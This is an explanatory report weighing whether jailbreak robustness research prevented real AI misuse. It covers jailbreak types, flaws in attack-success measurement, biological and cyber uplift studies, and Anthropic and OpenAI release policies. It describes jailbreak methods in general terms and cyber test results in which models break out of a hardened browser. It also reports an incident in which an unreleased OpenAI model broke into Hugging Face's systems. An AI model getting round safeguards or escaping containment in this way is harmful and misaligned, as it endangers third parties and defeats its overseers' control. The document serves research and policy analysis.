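# Did jailbreak robustness research help prevent real misuse of AI?

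## What is a jailbreak, and what is jailbreak research accused of?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI language model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Since 2023, researchers have published many jailbreaks, along with defences and benchmarks for comparing the two. Critics, some of them prominent in the field, say that too much of this work went into tricking chatbots into giving rude or forbidden answers of little consequence. Defenders reply that it led to the protections that let developers release models capable of helping with biological and cyber attacks. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides often mean different things by "jailbreak".

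### How models learn to refuse, and why refusal fails

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and it absorbs hazardous knowledge along with the rest. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples and ratings so that it follows ordinary instructions and declines harmful ones. A fine-tuned chatbot will normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but the knowledge is still in the model. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025) explains that a jailbreak gets around the refusal to reach that knowledge, and that the name comes from unlocking an iPhone's operating system to gain extra features.

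Refusal is fragile partly because the model learns it from examples, and no developer can supply an example of every way to phrase a request. An attacker can wrap a request in a story, put it in code or translate it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, notes that such a disguise may put the request into a form the model has had less safety training on. Image-recognition researchers had an easier version of this problem because they agreed to study only tiny changes to a picture, which gave attackers and defenders a common limit. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that no comparable limit makes sense for chatbots, where any text might be an attack.

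Whether a chatbot refuses also depends partly on chance. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so a request refused once may get an answer the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a small chatbot that anyone can download, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. For half of the requests, a language model acting as judge scored at least one answer as harmful. Some of the output was incoherent or off topic, so the figure is rough, but it fits the paper's description of refusal as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

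Developers of the most capable models therefore no longer rely on refusal alone. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a released model from helping with harm: training to refuse, monitoring, account bans, limits on access, and classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that scan prompts, answers or both and block what they classify as harmful. Developers and outside testers look for gaps by red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission. A prompt that defeats refusal training in a bare model, one with no other safeguards, may still fail against a product in which a classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Much of the argument about jailbreak research depends on whether the researchers attacked a bare model or a product with these added safeguards.

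### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes minor jailbreaks. The company sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a margin of safety, and it calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests within that margin.

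The distinction matters because serious weapons work takes many steps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, argues that a person without training gains much from a model only if its answers are detailed and correct, cover the great majority of the steps, and are reliable, since such a person cannot check them. One offensive or alarming reply meets none of these conditions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about red teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate and harmful information. The institute's team needed about five hours to break one model's protection against biological misuse. They needed only about ten minutes to break the same model on other harmful subjects, and a posted screenshot of a toxic reply probably comes from a jailbreak of this easier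 kind.

"Universal" has no single definition. Sharma and colleagues require that a technique work on "the vast majority of queries" in a domain, while Anthropic has elsewhere written only of the majority. Anthropic's bounty programme, which paid outsiders for breaking an early version of its classifiers, used ten fixed questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. A stricter version of the test required detail similar to the unrestricted model's. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI count a technique as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five domains. A technique that worked on eight questions in ten would therefore be universal by FAR.AI's definition but not by the bounty programme's.

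Whether a model appears robust can depend on what a study measures. *AI Security Leaderboard* records no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model released in June 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports 620 confirmed harmful replies from the same model. Both results can be true because the second study counted individual harmful replies, not universal jailbreaks.

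### Who decides that an attack worked?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. These two rates can differ widely. If every try has the same independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that works once in a hundred tries. Its success rate is 1% if the researcher allows one try per request and about 60% with 90 tries, although the attack is no better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Microsoft, reports mismatches of this sort in well-cited studies and likens them to a medical trial that compares three-year survival in one group of patients with two-year survival in the other.

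*JailbreakBench* (2024), a shared test suite, also states that "there is no standardized definition of a valid jailbreak". Having experts read the answers is slow and expensive, so most studies use an automated judge to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. According to Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the earliest judges searched for stock phrases of refusal and scored any answer without one as a success. Later studies use a classifier trained for the task or ask a general-purpose language model to grade the answer.

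These methods can give almost opposite results. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small chatbots and scored the results in three ways. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. It ranked first by the first two methods and last by the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one chatbot and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

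Strict automated judges overlook successful jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. Three language-model judges caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that people had marked as harmful. A dedicated classifier caught 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was a false alarm. False alarms are especially damaging when a researcher generates many answers and stops at the first one the judge labels harmful. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate ranked last after correction for such errors.

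Better judges exist. Mu tested six on the same human-labelled answers, and the best agreed with the human labels in 92.3% of cases on one dataset. On a harder dataset without outright refusals, people had labelled as failures more than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successful jailbreaks. FAR.AI compared its own judges with human labels on 600 attempts and found 89.0% agreement. Its judges rarely counted a failed attempt as a jailbreak but missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, so it probably undercounts them.

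Because these errors can make a success rate too high or too low, reducing old rates by a fixed amount will not correct them. Comparing two models can still be informative if both are tested with the same attacks, the same number of tries and the same judge. Headline percentages from different papers are usually not comparable in this way, so claims based on comparing them call for caution, whichever side of the dispute makes them.

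### The charge

The strongest version of the charge is that much published work used single prompts to attack chatbots that had no protection beyond their training to refuse, and sought content that anyone could find with a search engine or work out with a little thought. Critics say researchers worked this way because it was easy to measure. The models are free to download, the lists of forbidden requests are public, and a short script can count the refusals. On this view, the results showed almost nothing about whether anyone could use a well-guarded model to cause serious harm.

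The habit continued in the October 2026 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, which used chatbots of seven or eight billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and 50 requests from AdvBench, a public list from 2023. One request is for a letter of false accusations to somebody's employer, which a spiteful person can write without help. Vicuna, one of the chatbots, complied with 24% of the requests when the researchers simply asked, as judged by a language model. Familiar test material is useful in a study of measurement, but a new attack that works on Vicuna defeats only weak safeguards.

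Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who do this research. Rando calls jailbreaking "a new ImageNet competition", after the image-recognition contest, and says that academics chase "marginally higher attack success rates" by inventing yet another fictional scenario for a trick everyone knows works. As evidence, he notes that the field still tests robustness with an early automated attack and rarely uses its slightly improved successors. He thinks software security did better. After the first famous paper on buffer overflows, a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory, researchers looked for new kinds of exploit and for defences instead of writing hundreds of variations on the original. He concludes that, for people who want safer models, jailbreaks "have a small probability of taking you somewhere meaningful".

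Rando and three co-authors from Anthropic and ETH Zurich have also made a more fundamental complaint. They argue that "harmful" has no formal definition, that nobody can bound what an attacker may try, and that companies change their systems without notice. Under those conditions, they say, the field cannot tell whether it is advancing, and another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". Anthropic, in a list of research it would like to see, asks for benchmarks that measure whether a jailbroken model gives "useful answers that enable dangerous misuse in practice". Counting how often a model fails to refuse does not measure that.

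None of these critics condemns the whole field. Rando credits the first jailbreak papers with exposing a real weakness, and he still wants researchers to attack systems whose makers claim they are robust. Some colleagues told him that even incremental papers train people and build shared knowledge. He largely agrees, though he would rather those people worked on more promising problems. Others said that models are getting harder to break. Rando agrees but attributes most of the improvement to closed systems with many components, which outsiders cannot study properly. His complaint is therefore compatible with much of the defence of jailbreak research, provided that the useful research was the part aimed at guarded systems.

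An attacker who gets past a strong model's safeguards can expect to find most of its ability intact. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several of Anthropic's models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. These results weaken the older objection that a successful attacker would often gain little, which was based on earlier studies that found jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.

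### The defence

Those who think that the research paid off rely on a chain of five claims:

1. Bypasses matter once a model can give real help with a biological or cyber attack.
2. Resistance to jailbreaks, above all to universal ones, became a condition of releasing such models.
3. Published research and public testing fed the safeguards that provide this resistance.
4. The safeguards hold well enough to hinder people who try to get round them.
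5. There is less misuse as a result than there would otherwise have been.

Sharma and colleagues nearly state the first and last steps of this chain. They aim to allow the wide release of models with advanced scientific abilities, and in 2025 they forecast that preventing universal jailbreaks would greatly reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction once that danger became substantial.

Some steps in a chain like this can hold while others fail. A company might build strong safeguards almost entirely from its own work, so the public would be safer but the academic literature would deserve little of the credit. Or published research might have shaped the safeguards from the start, but attackers might have moved to a model without them. The evidence is also uneven. Release policies are public, and testers can measure how long a safeguard takes to break, but abandoned attacks seldom leave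 a record.

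## Why does a jailbreak matter more when a model can help with a biological or cyber attack?

A jailbreak can do more harm when the model is more useful to an attacker. Researchers call this usefulness "uplift", meaning how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools and information already available. The easily found answers that critics complain about provide almost no uplift. The defence of jailbreak research therefore depends on whether newer models can help attackers solve problems they couldn't otherwise solve.

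### The attacker developers have in mind

Anthropic planned its first strong safeguards around an attacker with little training. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes individuals or groups with "basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who want to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. After consulting biosecurity specialists, the company concluded that such projects demand a lot of knowledge and skill, fail easily, and often have at least one step where people get stuck. Most of the danger from AI would therefore come from help with long processes over many exchanges. Anthropic keeps its detailed scenarios private to avoid encouraging attempts.

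This threat model also explains what the company is less worried about. It did not design these safeguards to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin, although in practice they often block such questions too. Nor does it expect an attacker to gain much from a jailbreak that makes the model considerably less capable. (As Zhu and colleagues found, though, jailbreaks take little away from the strongest models.)

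### Ten answers in a row

Suppose a project needs ten correct answers from a model, and a jailbreak obtains each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of obtaining all ten is *p*^10, which is about 6 in a million at *p* = 0.3 and about 60% at *p* = 0.95. The jailbreak with the higher *p* is about three times as likely to obtain any one answer, but about 100,000 times as likely to obtain all ten. An attacker needs a *p* of about 0.93 for an even chance of obtaining them all.

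This is the main reason defenders concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covers universal jailbreaks that are both highly effective and publicly known, which an attacker with no jailbreaking skill could copy.

The assumption of independence may not hold, however, because a technique that works on one question about a subject will probably work on the next. Suppose a jailbreak works on all ten questions 30% of the time and on none of them the rest of the time. Its average success rate is still 30%, but its chance of delivering all ten answers is also 30%, rather than the 6 in a million that independence would imply. Another jailbreak might always fail on one essential question, and then its chance of delivering all ten is zero, however high its average. The average success rate therefore doesn't show how likely a jailbreak is to deliver every answer.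 Anthropic's bounty programme avoided this problem by requiring all ten.

Attackers can also try again. With ten tries per question, the jailbreak with *p* = 0.3 gets at least one correct answer to a given question 97% of the time, and to all ten questions about 75% of the time. Retrying helps only an attacker who can tell which answer is correct, which a novice often cannot. It also takes dozens of suspicious prompts, which give the developer many chances to detect the attack. Attackers can also get some answers elsewhere. If textbooks supply seven of the ten, the same jailbreak has to supply only three, which it does 2.7% of the time without retries.

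The calculation also leaves out the practical work of carrying out an attack, which matters a great deal in biology. A correct answer about growing cells is of little use to someone who keeps contaminating them.

### Which models have developers treated as dangerous?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Since 2025, both companies have announced that particular models had reached a threshold, or that they were taking precautions because a model might have.

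In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections that none of its earlier models had needed. This was a precaution, as the company had not determined that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice build a weapon. But Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on stand-in tasks, including some about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic's policy requires the stronger protections even when the company just can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold.

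OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching High in biology, and in July it designated a model High in biology for the first time. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cyber security. The model's system card described this step too as a precaution.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological danger, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, a different group from the novices considered in 2025. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July, and did the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.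 It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber security. A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level.

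The second announcement included evidence from OpenAI's own testing. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. The scores came from a version with fewer restrictions than the ordinary product, which is the right version for estimating what the model might do if jailbroken.

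In October, OpenAI also gave the Critical label to GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model, which it released to all ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers with the protections it had built for Astra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). On 5 November it gave the same label to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model for a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

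### How good are the models at biology?

The biological designations are based largely on written and computer-based tests, on which the models do very well. In *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio (2026), an independent tester of biological risk, gave OpenAI's November flagship a set of difficult virology questions. The model scored about 61%, excluding questions it refused to answer, while human experts score about 22%. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in performance.

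Such scores can depend on how the tester treats refusals. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI offers to approved laboratories, answered 78.3% of the questions correctly on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. That is just under the 80% that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training might conceal, the score rose to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the High mark on three of four tests. OpenAI kept it at High, one level below Critical, and added that the tests do not fully measure the ability to cause harm.

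Anthropic has also asked teams of experts to work on demanding projects with its models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The blogger agrees, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have changed its conclusion.

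All these tests measure what a model knows or how much it helps experts. They don't measure whether it can turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker, and the evidence on that suggests it can't.

### What happened when novices tried it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

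The researchers set five tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received only broad goals and had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use as a tool.

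Only 4 of 77 people (5.2%) with AI models completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) with only the internet, a difference well within what chance would produce. The models' best result was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI models also got further on average through the individual steps, even when they did not finish.

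In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why they did not help more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more were no more successful at cell culture than those who used them less.

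So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore devised another analysis after the main results were in, pooling all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A moderate benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

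This is the best public evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2025 could enable a novice to make a virus. It is especially awkward for Anthropic because the participants had access to Claude Opus 4, and the company had activated ASL-3 for that model five weeks before the trial began. It also changes the meaning of the arithmetic above, because a universal jailbreak might deliver all ten answers 60% of the time, but a novice who has them may still fail in the lab.

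The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, and combine tasks that the researchers had separated and partly simplified. But a determined attacker might practise for longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better than the participants did. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of them never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have also improved since mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

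Developers reply that they have to act before there is proof. Anthropic said it activated ASL-3 early because it wanted the protections ready before a model needed them and expected to need practice in running them. It added that dangerous abilities take longer to assess as a model nears the threshold, and that it might withdraw the protections if Opus 4 proved not to need them. The trial supports the point that assessment takes time, since two new models came out while it was running and the results appeared six months after it ended.

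Being unable to rule out a danger is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the danger exists. The ASL-3 decision was made on that basis, so it is weak evidence that jailbreaks of Opus 4 mattered. The evidence is stronger for the models of late 2026, which score much higher in tests by developers and outside testers, but it still does not include a laboratory result.

### Attacks on computer networks

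In cyber security, testers can let a model carry out the whole attack in a simulation, so the evidence is more direct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had long used exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. Each exercise tests only one skill, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

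Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs shortly afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation called "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs.

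Ten runs are too few to rank models that score 2 and 3. But in a long attack, a small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of completed attacks. If the 32 steps were independent, a model that got 96.3% of steps right would finish about 30% of the time, and one that got 98.4% right would finish about 60% of the time.

The simulations were easier to attack than a well-run company network. The Decoder points out that they had no active defenders or security monitoring, and that models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The results are therefore better evidence about poorly protected networks than about well-defended ones. OpenAI's later tests of Astra against a hardened browser and operating system partly address this limitation, but they had no active defenders either.

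These results give more reason to worry about jailbreaks in cyber security than the novice trial gives in biology. A model that can run commands does the work itself, so the attacker's lack of skill matters less. It can also often detect a failed step immediately and try another way, whereas a novice in a lab may wait days to learn that the cells have died. A narrow jailbreak can be dangerous too, because a skilled criminal may need only one working attack on an unknown flaw. The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

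## When did resistance to universal jailbreaks become a condition of release?

Anthropic has treated resistance to universal jailbreaks as a condition of releasing its most capable models since 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. A month earlier, OpenAI adopted a looser condition, under which resisting jailbreaks is one of several ways to make a dangerous model safe enough to release. Each company set its own condition and can change it.

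How binding these release conditions are is debatable. They can come from a company's promise to itself, a law, or a direct government order, such as the one issued against Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Companies made their promises first, and lawmakers later built on them.

### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, listing levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would need. It also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced many of the technical measures it had prescribed for ASL-3 with outcomes it had to achieve, so that it could adapt its safeguards more freely.

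The main requirement was that Anthropic's safeguards be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. To show this, the company had to meet seven criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What it relied on for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had mapped the ways an attacker could cause a catastrophe | Consultations with weapons and biosecurity experts |
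| Defence in depth | Build layers that each catch what the others miss | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, a bug bounty |
| Red teaming | Show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently | Tests of earlier and pre-release classifiers, a bug bounty |
| Rapid remediation | Find and fix jailbreaks before they add meaningfully to the danger | Retraining classifiers on reported jailbreaks |
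| Monitoring | Say in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable, and review it regularly | Checks on past conversations, a bug bounty, reports from outside firms |
| Trusted users | Set rules for lifting restrictions, with other controls to compensate | Vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | Document that the protections also hold where partners run the model | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere |

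The ASL-3 criteria mention jailbreaks but not universal ones. The lower standard, ASL-2, which covered all of Anthropic's earlier models, did include a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic made them the main test for ASL-3 through its interpretation of its own rule, which it set out in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

Anthropic concedes in that report that people could reasonably interpret the rule in several ways. It saw no sound way to quantify the robustness it needed, because there are no solid statistics on how likely AI is to help someone build such a weapon. It decided that it had to identify the most likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" on them. When Anthropic made its promise, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it interpreted the promise as a commitment to end that. It rejected stricter interpretations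 that would have required it to block very unlikely paths too, or to have safeguards that never failed.

### How many jailbreaks are too many?

Under this interpretation, Anthropic could release a model even if it expected people to find universal jailbreaks occasionally. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would generally be available on no more than 10–20% of days, where 20% is 73 days a year.

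The tolerance makes sense only if a novice needs help for weeks or months, as Anthropic assumed, because then a jailbreak that stopped working after a day would leave the project unfinished. But an attacker who could use a jailbreak one day in five would still have about 11 days of access during an eight-week project, and could save up questions for those days. Anthropic also admits that a novice might quickly get a full plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It considered this less likely and left such attacks out of its main analysis, although it thinks its safeguards reduce that danger too.

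The speed at which Anthropic can repair its classifiers therefore matters as well as their strength. To test this, the company split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming into older and newer sets. A language model wrote variations on the older attacks, and Anthropic trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, although deploying it could take days.

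The test probably shows the best case for repair, since both halves of the data came from the same red-teaming effort. Anthropic found that the method helps less against attacks unlike those in the training data. It expected that a sophisticated attack exposing a basic weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

Anthropic can't fix a jailbreak until it learns of it, so the standard includes bounties and monitoring. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released, and said the programme would help it meet ASL-3. The programme was due to end on 18 May, four days before Opus 4 came out, and the participants then moved to testing the new model. Anthropic also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets, and ran slower but more accurate classifiers over past conversations.

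A jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret is harder to deal with. Anthropic thought such an attack unlikely because the attacker would have to find the technique well before bounty hunters or people who post jailbreaks publicly did. This assumes that all these people look for weaknesses in roughly the same places. If an attacker finds something the others would never try, Anthropic has to rely on its monitoring.

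### Did Opus 4 meet the standard?

Anthropic concluded that it did. The classifiers it planned to release stopped 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. They also stopped 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty programme, while the previous classifiers stopped 93.1%.

However, known attacks are a fairly easy test. The largest public trial by human attackers had used older classifiers that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic released smaller classifiers, adjusted to block fewer harmless requests, and acknowledged that they might be less robust than the trial suggested. At launch they covered only biological weapons, so the company had not made resistance to universal jailbreaks a condition of release in every dangerous domain.

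Bounty hunters and other red teamers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks before the launch. Anthropic went ahead because it had a fix for each one. It interpreted the standard to mean that a successful attack during testing would block the release only if the company could not repair the safeguards well enough.

### OpenAI's looser condition

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, bars the company from releasing a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

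The framework describes three arguments that OpenAI might use to show that malicious users won't cause such harm: that the model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable, or that only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI could therefore release a model that is easy to jailbreak, as long as it gave access only to people it trusted. If anyone can use the model, OpenAI can't make the third argument and has to rely mainly on monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks.

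OpenAI decides case by case how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the High standard "super vague" because sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right aim at any level of danger. The complaint is fair, because outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's wording, for example, how many hours of expert attack a safeguard should withstand.

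OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether to release a model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the leaders can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

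The framework is much stricter about Critical models. OpenAI must protect them even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But on 18 August 2026, 11 days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

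OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing power. It is debatable whether this amounts to the halt that the framework describes, since on 18 August OpenAI had said only that Astra might be Critical.

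The pause is also poor evidence that jailbreak resistance delays models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of the company's safety work to Astra's test results and to an incident during testing in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident mainly raised concern about whether OpenAI could contain its own models.

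OpenAI has since published separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI has a system to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Jailbreak resistance is now one of a larger set of conditions, many of which apply long before public release.

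### What Anthropic kept and what it dropped

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company no longer promises to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors do, and it dropped the general pledge to pause if it can't. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. In its view, if a careful company stopped while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

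Anthropic's rewritten policy separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plan keeps the safeguards built against universal jailbreaks. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", vetting for users who want exemptions, red teaming and bug bounties.

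The recommendation for the industry is more explicit about jailbreaks than the old criteria. It says a developer should make a strong case that people can't reliably and sustainably get round its protections by jailbreaking. Anthropic expects to meet this test continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. The recommended test is stricter for models that could help create new kinds of weapon. Even well-funded teams should be unlikely to jailbreak these models reliably. For models at that level, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

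Some promises to delay remain. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It will also delay if its own protections are worse than its competitors' and those competitors can all show that they have contained the risk. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A model below that threshold would not trigger either promise, even if it could help a novice make a known weapon. In other situations, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to do so.

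The policy also lets Anthropic change its safeguards after a release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing its current protections, and it must then either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. In 2023 it had promised to stop if its protections were inadequate, whereas the current rule mostly requires it to disclose its protections and explain when they change.

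### Which launches did the rules change?

Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case. Anthropic activated stronger protections for it but not for Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation that had improved less and did not come near the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic released Opus 4 to the public with classifiers that blocked some biological questions, and organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption.

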